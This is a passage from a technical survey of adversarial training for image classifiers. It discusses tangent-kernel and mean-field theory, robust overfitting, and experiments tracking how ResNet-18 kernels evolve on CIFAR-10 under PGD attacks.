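| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 95.74 | 0.00 | 91.79 | 61.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 86.28 | 45.13 | 10.88 | 67.88 |
| SVHN | ordinary | 96.84 | 0.16 | 73.91 | 65.38 |
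| SVHN | adversarial | 91.99 | 58.55 | 35.50 | 77.04 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced accuracy on non-robust features to chance but raised accuracy on robust features by less than seven percentage points. The ordinarily trained network already classified 61% of the robust-feature images correctly, although in the proof A is still tiny after ordinary training. This result is closer to feature purification, in which ordinary training has already found most of the robust part. The measurement is also partly circular, because "robust feature" here means whatever an adversarially trained network represents.

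A separate test on CIFAR-10 used attacks that imitate either the robust or the non-robust features of another class. Against an ordinarily trained network, attacks imitating non-robust features succeeded in 54% to 80% of cases, depending on the pair of classes, while attacks imitating robust features succeeded in 1% to 11%.

The proof analyzes the growth of A and B separately because the features are perpendicular and occupy different patches. In photographs, shape and texture share the same pixels, so an attack on one would disturb the other and their growth rates would interact. The one-step attack also benefits from features that lie exactly along coordinate axes. Li and Li leave deep networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD to future work.

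### Learning part of the signal and memorising the rest

Adversarial training doesn't always produce robust features. Networks that show robust overfitting usually still classify new, unattacked images well. Li and Li (2025) give two explanations for this combination in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*.

One explanation is that fitting the training set robustly can take far fewer parameters than classifying new inputs robustly. Suppose the classes lie more than 2ρ apart, and a network of moderate size classifies unattacked inputs well but isn't robust. Adding roughly nd parameters is enough for robust interpolation, because the network can then replace its prediction with the memorised label inside each training input's perturbation ball. A classifier that is robust on new inputs may need exponentially many parameters, as in the worst-case bound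 discussed earlier.

Li and Li suggest that adversarial training may end up at the smaller network. The size comparison alone doesn't prove this, because it doesn't show which network gradient descent finds. Their measurements are loosely consistent with the idea. Widening a WideResNet-34 tenfold on CIFAR-10 raised its robust training accuracy from 64% to 99.6%, but its robust test accuracy only from 43% to 50%. On MNIST, adversarial training led the smallest networks to predict the same digit for every input, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

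The other explanation comes from analyzing the training dynamics. Each input has one signal patch, equal to y times a fixed vector of norm α, and several patches of Gaussian noise with much smaller norm. The two-layer convolutional network has width of order n, a cubic or higher odd power as its activation, and small Gaussian initial weights. The training loss mixes attacked and unattacked inputs. The attack is exact, but it can change the signal patch only, along the signal direction.

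For d = 10,000, the theorem's radius is about 99% of α. Take α = 10 and ρ = 9.9, with a cubic activation, and let S be the strength with which the network has learned the signal direction. The signal patch contributes α³S = 1,000S to the output without an attack, and 0.1³S = 0.001S with one. Training goes through three stages:

1. S grows until 1,000S is about 1. The network now classifies unattacked inputs correctly.
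2. S nearly stops growing. The unattacked inputs have little loss left, and the attacked ones contain almost no signal, so they hardly strengthen it.
3. The network learns the noise patches of each training input, which are the same at every step and which the attack can't touch. Eventually the noise alone produces an output of about 1, with the correct sign, on every attacked training input.

A new unattacked input has its full signal, so the network labels it correctly. On a new attacked input, the attack leaves only a millionth of the signal's contribution and the noise was not seen in training, so the robust test error is at least about 1/2. In the mixture data of the previous section, a smaller radius leaves enough signal for robustness to carry over to new inputs.

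The result depends on the restriction on the attack. Suppose the noise has length 1 and the attacker can change any patch, with the same limit of 9.9 on the total size of the change. Reversing the noise takes a change of size 2, which leaves 9.7 for the signal patch. The memorised noise then pushes the output toward the wrong label, and only about 0.00003 of signal output opposes it. The network would misclassify its own training inputs under this attack, so training against it would have to find a different solution. Attacks on photographs can change every pixel, so this step of the proof fails for natural images. The theorem also doesn't cover deeper networks, in which later layers receive noise that earlier layers have already transformed.

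In Li and Li's simulation, the trained network correctly classified 100% of attacked training inputs, 98.5% of new unattacked inputs and 17.5% of new attacked ones. But Li and Li set both α and ρ to 10, so the attacker could erase the signal completely and no classifier could have had a robust accuracy above 50%. The simulation therefore illustrates the memorisation stage but not the theorem's main point, that training can fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists.

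### Infinite width with moving features

All of these proofs depend on hand-built data. A more general approach lets the width go to infinity but scales the network so that its features keep changing during training. In this mean-field limit, the output is an average over neurons, so the distribution of the neurons' weights fully describes the network.

For a convex loss, this makes the robust training loss convex in the distribution of neurons, although it isn't convex in the weights. Suppose two such networks each have a robust training loss of 0.2, and a third takes half its neurons from each. The third network's output at every input is the average of theirs, so its robust training loss is at most 0.2. Convexity doesn't by itself prove convergence, because gradient descent has to move each neuron continuously and can't simply swap neurons between networks.

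*On adversarial robustness and the use of Wasserstein ascent-descent dynamics* (2023) comes closest to a convergence theory for adversarial training in the mean-field limit. It treats the learner and the adversary as distributions, with the learner moving down the loss and the adversary moving up. It analyses how finite systems of particles approach the mean-field limit and how that limit behaves after long training, and presents its results as a counterpart to global convergence theorems for ordinary training of shallow networks. Its adversary acts on the data distribution, a broader setting than a PGD attack on each training input. *A Mean-Field Analysis of Neural Stochastic Gradient Descent-Ascent for Functional Minimax Optimization* (2024) uses related tools to prove convergence for a different min-max problem, without perturbed inputs.

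Standard mean-field scaling breaks down in deep networks because signals or gradients vanish, as *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) explains. The usual replacement is the *maximal-update parametrisation*, which scales each layer so that its features can change substantially at any width. In shallow networks the two scalings coincide, up to symmetries. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) combines global convergence with feature learning under the maximal-update parametrisation, but for ordinary training. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to do the same for adversarial training, or even to derive its limit under this scaling.

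Real networks usually follow neither scaling exactly. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that the standard parametrisation also becomes lazy at infinite width if the training steps are small enough. It suggests that practical networks still learn features because they have finite width and take larger steps than the infinite-width analysis allows.

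## Whether real networks stay in the lazy regime during adversarial training

The convergence theorems describe networks whose tangent kernel barely changes during training. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 checked this on real networks during adversarial training by comparing the kernel before training with the kernel after each epoch. In all three, the kernel changed a lot in the first few epochs and then almost stopped changing. One study found that it later started changing again.

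### Computing the kernel of a finite network

The *empirical tangent kernel* of a finite network on N inputs is the N × N matrix K = JJᵀ, where each row of J is the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights at one input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this matrix depends on the chosen inputs and the current weights.

ResNet-18, the image classifier in two of the studies, has about 11 million weights. On CIFAR-10 it has ten outputs, so each image gives ten gradients. For all 50,000 training images, J would have 500,000 rows and about 5.5 trillion entries. Both studies therefore use a sample of 500 images and average the per-class kernels into one 500 × 500 matrix.

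*Kernel distance* compares two such matrices by the angle between them, treating each as one long vector:

distance(K_1, K_2) = 1 − (K_1·K_2)/(‖K_1‖ ‖K_2‖)

Under the two-layer kernel from the first section, two inputs 60 degrees apart each have similarity 1/2 to themselves and 1/6 to each other. If training changes the 1/6 to −1/6, the distance from the initial kernel is 0.2. If training instead doubles every entry of the kernel matrix, the distance is 0. The measure therefore ignores changes in scale, although the lazy theory requires the scale to stay fixed too.

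*Label alignment* uses the same cosine to compare K with the matrix yyᵀ, whose entries are +1 for pairs of inputs with the same label and −1 for pairs with different labels. If the two inputs have opposite labels, the change from 1/6 to −1/6 raises the alignment from 0.45 to 0.89. With many classes, *kernel specialisation* measures how much better each class's kernel aligns with that class's labels than the average class kernel does, with a value of 1 meaning no specialisation.

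*Effective rank* measures how evenly the kernel spreads over its eigenvectors. It equals exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i), where p_i is the i-th eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. It is close to 1 if a single eigenvalue dominates and N if all N are equal. Because it depends only on the eigenvalues, it doesn't show which directions a kernel favours. In the example it is 1.89 both before and after the change, because the two eigenvectors swap eigenvalues.

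### A kernel that settles within 30 epochs

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs, some on clean images and others against a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 4/255. In both cases the kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs, but adversarial training led to a different kernel than standard training did.

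In a third setting, the networks trained for 50 epochs on unattacked images and then 50 epochs against the attack. The kernel moved again after the switch, but far less than it had at the start of training. Loo and colleagues infer that the kernel from ordinary training is closer to the adversarial kernel than to the initial one. With an attack radius of 8/255, the adversarial kernel took longer to settle and ended up slightly farther from the ordinary one.

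Networks thus leave the lazy regime early in both kinds of training. In a further test, adversarial examples computed from the initial kernel didn't fool fully trained networks at all. Loo and colleagues conclude that analyses based on the initial kernel, including the one by Gao and colleagues, may not accurately describe adversarial examples in practical networks.

### Training on a frozen kernel

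Loo and colleagues then tested how much robustness a kernel can provide by itself. They stopped training at epoch t and replaced the network with its linearisation around the current weights W_t, which fixes the kernel. In the *centred* version they also dropped the output f(x; W_t), so the new model's output starts at zero and the model learns only through the kernel. Paired initialisation also sets the output to zero at the start of training in Gao and colleagues' two-layer theorem.

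The centred model was trained for another 100 epochs, with or without attacks. The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs, for an attack radius of 4/255.

| Frozen kernel | Clean training: unattacked | Clean training: attacked | Adversarial training: unattacked | Adversarial training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At initialisation | 34.11 | 0.00 | 10.46 | 6.27 |
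| After 100 epochs of ordinary training | 85.06 | 41.41 | 84.85 | 76.15 |
| After 100 epochs of adversarial training | 79.65 | 55.46 | 81.23 | 57.50 |

For comparison, adversarial training of the full network reached 81.58% on unattacked images and 51.77% on attacked ones.

The first row is the closest published test of the theorems' setting on a practical architecture. The centred model is exactly linear in its weights, so with a convex loss such as cross-entropy the regret bound holds at any width. Yet adversarial training on the initial kernel did no better than guessing. Either 100 epochs were too few, or no nearby weights had a low robust loss. Both explanations are consistent with the theorems, which compare training only with the best nearby network. Adv-NTK, which uses infinitely wide kernels, did better than guessing but stayed below 27% at 8/255.

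With no attacks during training, the kernel frozen after ordinary training gave 41% robust accuracy, although the network that produced it had essentially none. Loo and colleagues attribute the gap to the early, non-robust kernels, which do most of the fitting. A trained network's output sums the contributions of every kernel it had during training, and by about epoch 30 the network has fit nearly all the data, so the more robust late kernel adds little. The 41% figure is uncertain, with a spread of almost 10 points between runs.

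The highest number in the table, 76.15%, is the most doubtful. Loo and colleagues have no clear explanation for it, but they speculate that ordinary training first learns the overall structure of the task and that adversarial training can then refine it more stably when only linear weights change.

They also caution that PGD was designed to fool ordinary networks and that nobody has shown it works well against linearised ones. This is a concern for ReLU networks because their linearised versions jump wherever an input change switches a neuron on or off. The gradient describes only the slope on the current side of a jump, so PGD may miss many adversarial examples. In a related experiment, adversarial examples computed for centred models were far less effective against fully trained networks than examples computed for ordinary ones. Loo and colleagues take this as a sign that the two rely on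 different features, but a weak attack would produce the same pattern.

### Almost frozen is not frozen

If a network's kernel hardly changes, one might expect the network to behave like its linearisation. Loo and colleagues tested this on networks that had reached 48.73% robust accuracy after 10 epochs of adversarial training. They subtracted the network's output at epoch 10, then continued training on unattacked images in two ways.

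With the kernel frozen, robust accuracy rose to 62.09%. With ordinary gradient steps at a small learning rate of 0.0001, robust accuracy fell to 44.99%, even though the kernel ended only 0.014 from its starting point, a rotation of less than 10 degrees. A learning rate 100 times larger doubled that distance and gave a robust accuracy of 44.39%.

This small change in the kernel went with a difference of 17 percentage points. Part of that difference may again come from PGD being weaker against the linearised model. But if the numbers are right, a small kernel distance alone doesn't justify treating late training as lazy.

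This was even clearer with batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network using running averages of the data. When the running averages could change during centred training, the kernel distance was only 0.0012, but robust accuracy dropped to 19.45% and accuracy on unattacked images to 30.80%.

### A third stage after the learning rate falls

In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) followed ResNet-18 through 200 epochs of training, using the standard schedule from Rice and colleagues, which divides the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. They compared ordinary training with three kinds of adversarial training at radius 8/255: a one-step attack, a ten-step PGD attack, and TE, a variant of PGD training that avoids robust overfitting.

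With every method, the kernel went through three stages:

1. It changed quickly during roughly the first 10 epochs.
2. It stayed almost constant until epoch 100.
3. After the first cut in the learning rate, it changed sharply again and kept changing until training ended.

The third stage begins at about the point where Rice and colleagues, using the same schedule, saw robust test error start to rise. The kernel therefore changes throughout robust overfitting, but Fu and Wang's explanation of it assumes a fixed kernel. The timing alone doesn't show that the changing kernel causes the overfitting. Li and colleagues leave both the overfitting and the reason for the three stages to future work.

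Loo and colleagues had found a higher effective rank in adversarially trained networks. Li and colleagues trained for longer and saw the same pattern before epoch 100, but afterwards the ranks for ordinary, one-step and PGD training were similar, and TE had a lower one. They conclude that effective rank doesn't indicate robustness. Specialisation measured on attacked images was a better indicator, and was close to 1 in the more robust networks. Specialisation on unattacked images showed no such relationship.

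The studies also disagree about the second stage. Li and colleagues report that all the training methods lead to the same kernel by then and differ only in the third stage, whereas Loo and colleagues found that adversarial training produces a distinct kernel within the first epochs. The disagreement may partly be a matter of degree, since Loo and colleagues also found that the standard and adversarial kernels were fairly close. Kernel distance between separate runs is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues found that networks with Gaussian and uniform initial weights reached similar accuracy and had kernels that evolved similarly, yet the final kernels were different.

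### Postponing the attack

If the attack hardly matters for the kernel before epoch 100, training could skip it until then. Skipping a ten-step attack cut the time per epoch from 90 seconds to 25. The table shows the results for TE on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

| Epochs on unattacked images first | Total time (seconds) | Unattacked accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
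|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,000 | 81.93 | 50.50 |
| 100 | 11,500 | 81.23 | 49.02 |
| 140 | 8,900 | 81.43 | 47.20 |
| 150 | 8,250 | 77.27 | 43.60 |
| 160 | 7,600 | 78.27 | 43.22 |

Omitting the attack for the first 100 epochs cut training time by 36% and lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues recommend switching to adversarial training between epochs 110 and 140. Robust accuracy falls much more if the switch comes at epoch 150 or later. A plausible reason is that the second cut in the learning rate has by then made the steps 100 times smaller than at the start, so the network can no longer change its features enough to become robust.

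These results agree with the experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which adversarial training worked about equally well whether it started from random weights or from an ordinarily trained network. The network seems to learn useful features in the early epochs, and can learn them almost as well from unattacked images as from attacked ones.

### Building attacks from the kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, started instead with networks that are close to lazy. For squared loss, the trained network's output f_t(x) has the closed form given earlier for Fu and Wang's analysis, with every clock equal to t because training uses no attack. Apart from the initial output, which the attack ignores, f_t(x) depends only on the labels y, the kernel matrix K of the training inputs X and the kernel values K(x, X). An attacker can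 differentiate this formula with respect to x and move each pixel by ρ in the direction that lowers y·f_t(x). This requires only the architecture and the training data, so the attacker can do it before training starts.

Tsilivis and Kempe compared the kernel with two-layer ReLU networks of 1,000 and 10,000 neurons, trained without attacks to classify MNIST digits and to tell cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. The kernel's gradients closely matched the networks' gradients throughout training. Perturbations computed from the kernel lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as direct attacks did, eventually to 0%. The random initial function made the lazy networks in an earlier section vulnerable, but it isn't needed to explain this result, because Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted the initial output when measuring the networks. The function that ordinary training learns in the kernel regime is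 also vulnerable.

In the same kind of test on ResNet-18, perturbations computed from the initial kernel did not transfer to trained networks. The initial kernel can therefore predict a network's weak points if training is lazy, but not in a practical network.

### Robust and fragile features of a kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe also split the fully trained prediction into one piece for each eigenvector v_i of K, with eigenvalue λ_i:

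f^(i)(x) = K(x, X) v_i (v_i·y)/λ_i

The n pieces, each treated as a *feature*, add up to the full prediction. A feature is useful if it classifies unseen images better than guessing, and robust if it still classifies some of them correctly when an attack targets that feature.

The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, across fully connected and convolutional kernels and on both datasets. Many others were useful but not robust, and looked like noise to people. One reason is that the piece f^(i) has RKHS norm |v_i·y|/√λ_i, so for the same effect on the training outputs, a smaller eigenvalue requires a larger norm, which allows the function to change more steeply. This is why, in the first section's example, fitting opposite labels took far more weight movement for inputs one degree apart than for inputs 60 degrees apart.

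Training fits the directions with large eigenvalues first, so an ordinary kernel network should learn its robust features early and later add fragile ones that improve accuracy. This would explain why robustness declines as training continues.

Keeping only the most robust features produced some robustness on the car and aeroplane task. On MNIST with all ten digits, however, no selection of features gave useful accuracy without sacrificing robustness. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the features of an ordinary kernel are unlikely to be enough and that something like adversarial training is necessary.

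They adversarially trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using 20-step PGD at radius 8/255, and tracked its kernel on one batch of images, recomputing the attacks as training proceeded. Compared with ordinary training, the kernel rotated farther and faster, then stopped rotating within a few epochs. It also placed more of its weight on the top 20 eigenvalues, where the robust features of ordinary kernels lie. It stayed orders of magnitude smaller than the ordinary kernel, which kept growing late in training.

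Tsilivis and Kempe did not observe a third stage. This is consistent with the findings of Li and colleagues, because Tsilivis and Kempe kept the learning rate fixed at 0.01, so there was no learning rate cut to make the kernel start changing again.

They also linearised the network, either at initialisation, after 25 epochs or after 50, and continued adversarial training on the linear model. Training didn't collapse, but it seemed to stagnate, while the full network kept improving. The earlier they linearised, the larger the gap between accuracy on unattacked and attacked images.

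### Larger networks

No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the tangent kernel during adversarial training on a network larger than ResNet-18. Recent measurements cover ordinary training, mostly on small samples. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel of a vision transformer over 800 epochs and found that it settled within 50 to 200 epochs, but computed it on only 10 training points. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) studied a four-layer fully connected network and a simple vision transformer, using about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, a limit set by GPU memory.

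There is also a theoretical reason to expect the weights to keep moving late in training. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) contrasts regression, where earlier work established that the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays fixed, with classification, where the kernel diverges. Cross-entropy approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit, so the weights must keep changing for the loss to keep falling.

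### Can a lazy theory start late?

Because the kernel settles early, the lazy analysis might still work if it started later in training. One could apply the regret argument around the weights at, say, epoch 30, after the network has learned its features, much as Zhang, Wang and Arora's bound allows for smooth two-layer networks. This would require the network to be nearly linear around those weights and a robust network to exist close by. Training on the frozen kernels supports the second condition, since it gave robust accuracies of 57.50% and 76.15%, although the attack used to measure them may be too weak.

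On the other reading, the theorems leave out the most important part of training. The initial kernel gave almost no robustness, and linearising early left the largest gap between unattacked and attacked accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' MNIST experiments, too, networks became robust only when their neurons could move far enough. On this view, a theorem that starts at epoch 30 would take the learned features as given, although how they arise most needs explaining.

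The evidence so far favours a mixture of the two. Features have to form early, outside the lazy regime, but the attack isn't needed while they form, because postponing it for 100 epochs does little harm. Most of the robustness can then arise after epoch 100, when the kernel is changing again on the usual schedule. So a lazy theory would fit best between epochs 10 and 100, which seem to be when the attack matters least.

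A more direct test would linearise the network at several points in training, including just before and just after each cut in the learning rate, and then continue adversarial training of both the linearised and the full network with the same attack and schedule. If both reached the same robust training loss when linearised at some epoch, a lazy theory could describe training from that epoch on. If the full network reached a lower loss after the cut, the third stage would involve learning that a fixed kernel can't reproduce. The comparison should use an attack that doesn't rely on gradients, because gradient-based attacks can miss adversarial examples where the linearised model's output jumps.

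A kernel measured on 500 images is also weak evidence that the linearisation holds at every input the attacker could choose, which the theorems require. One could search the perturbation balls for the inputs where the network and its linearisation differ most, and record that difference as training continues. Repeating this at several widths would show whether the difference shrinks as networks get wider. If it doesn't, the lazy analysis is inaccurate even for very wide networks, including when they are linearised around a learned kernel.
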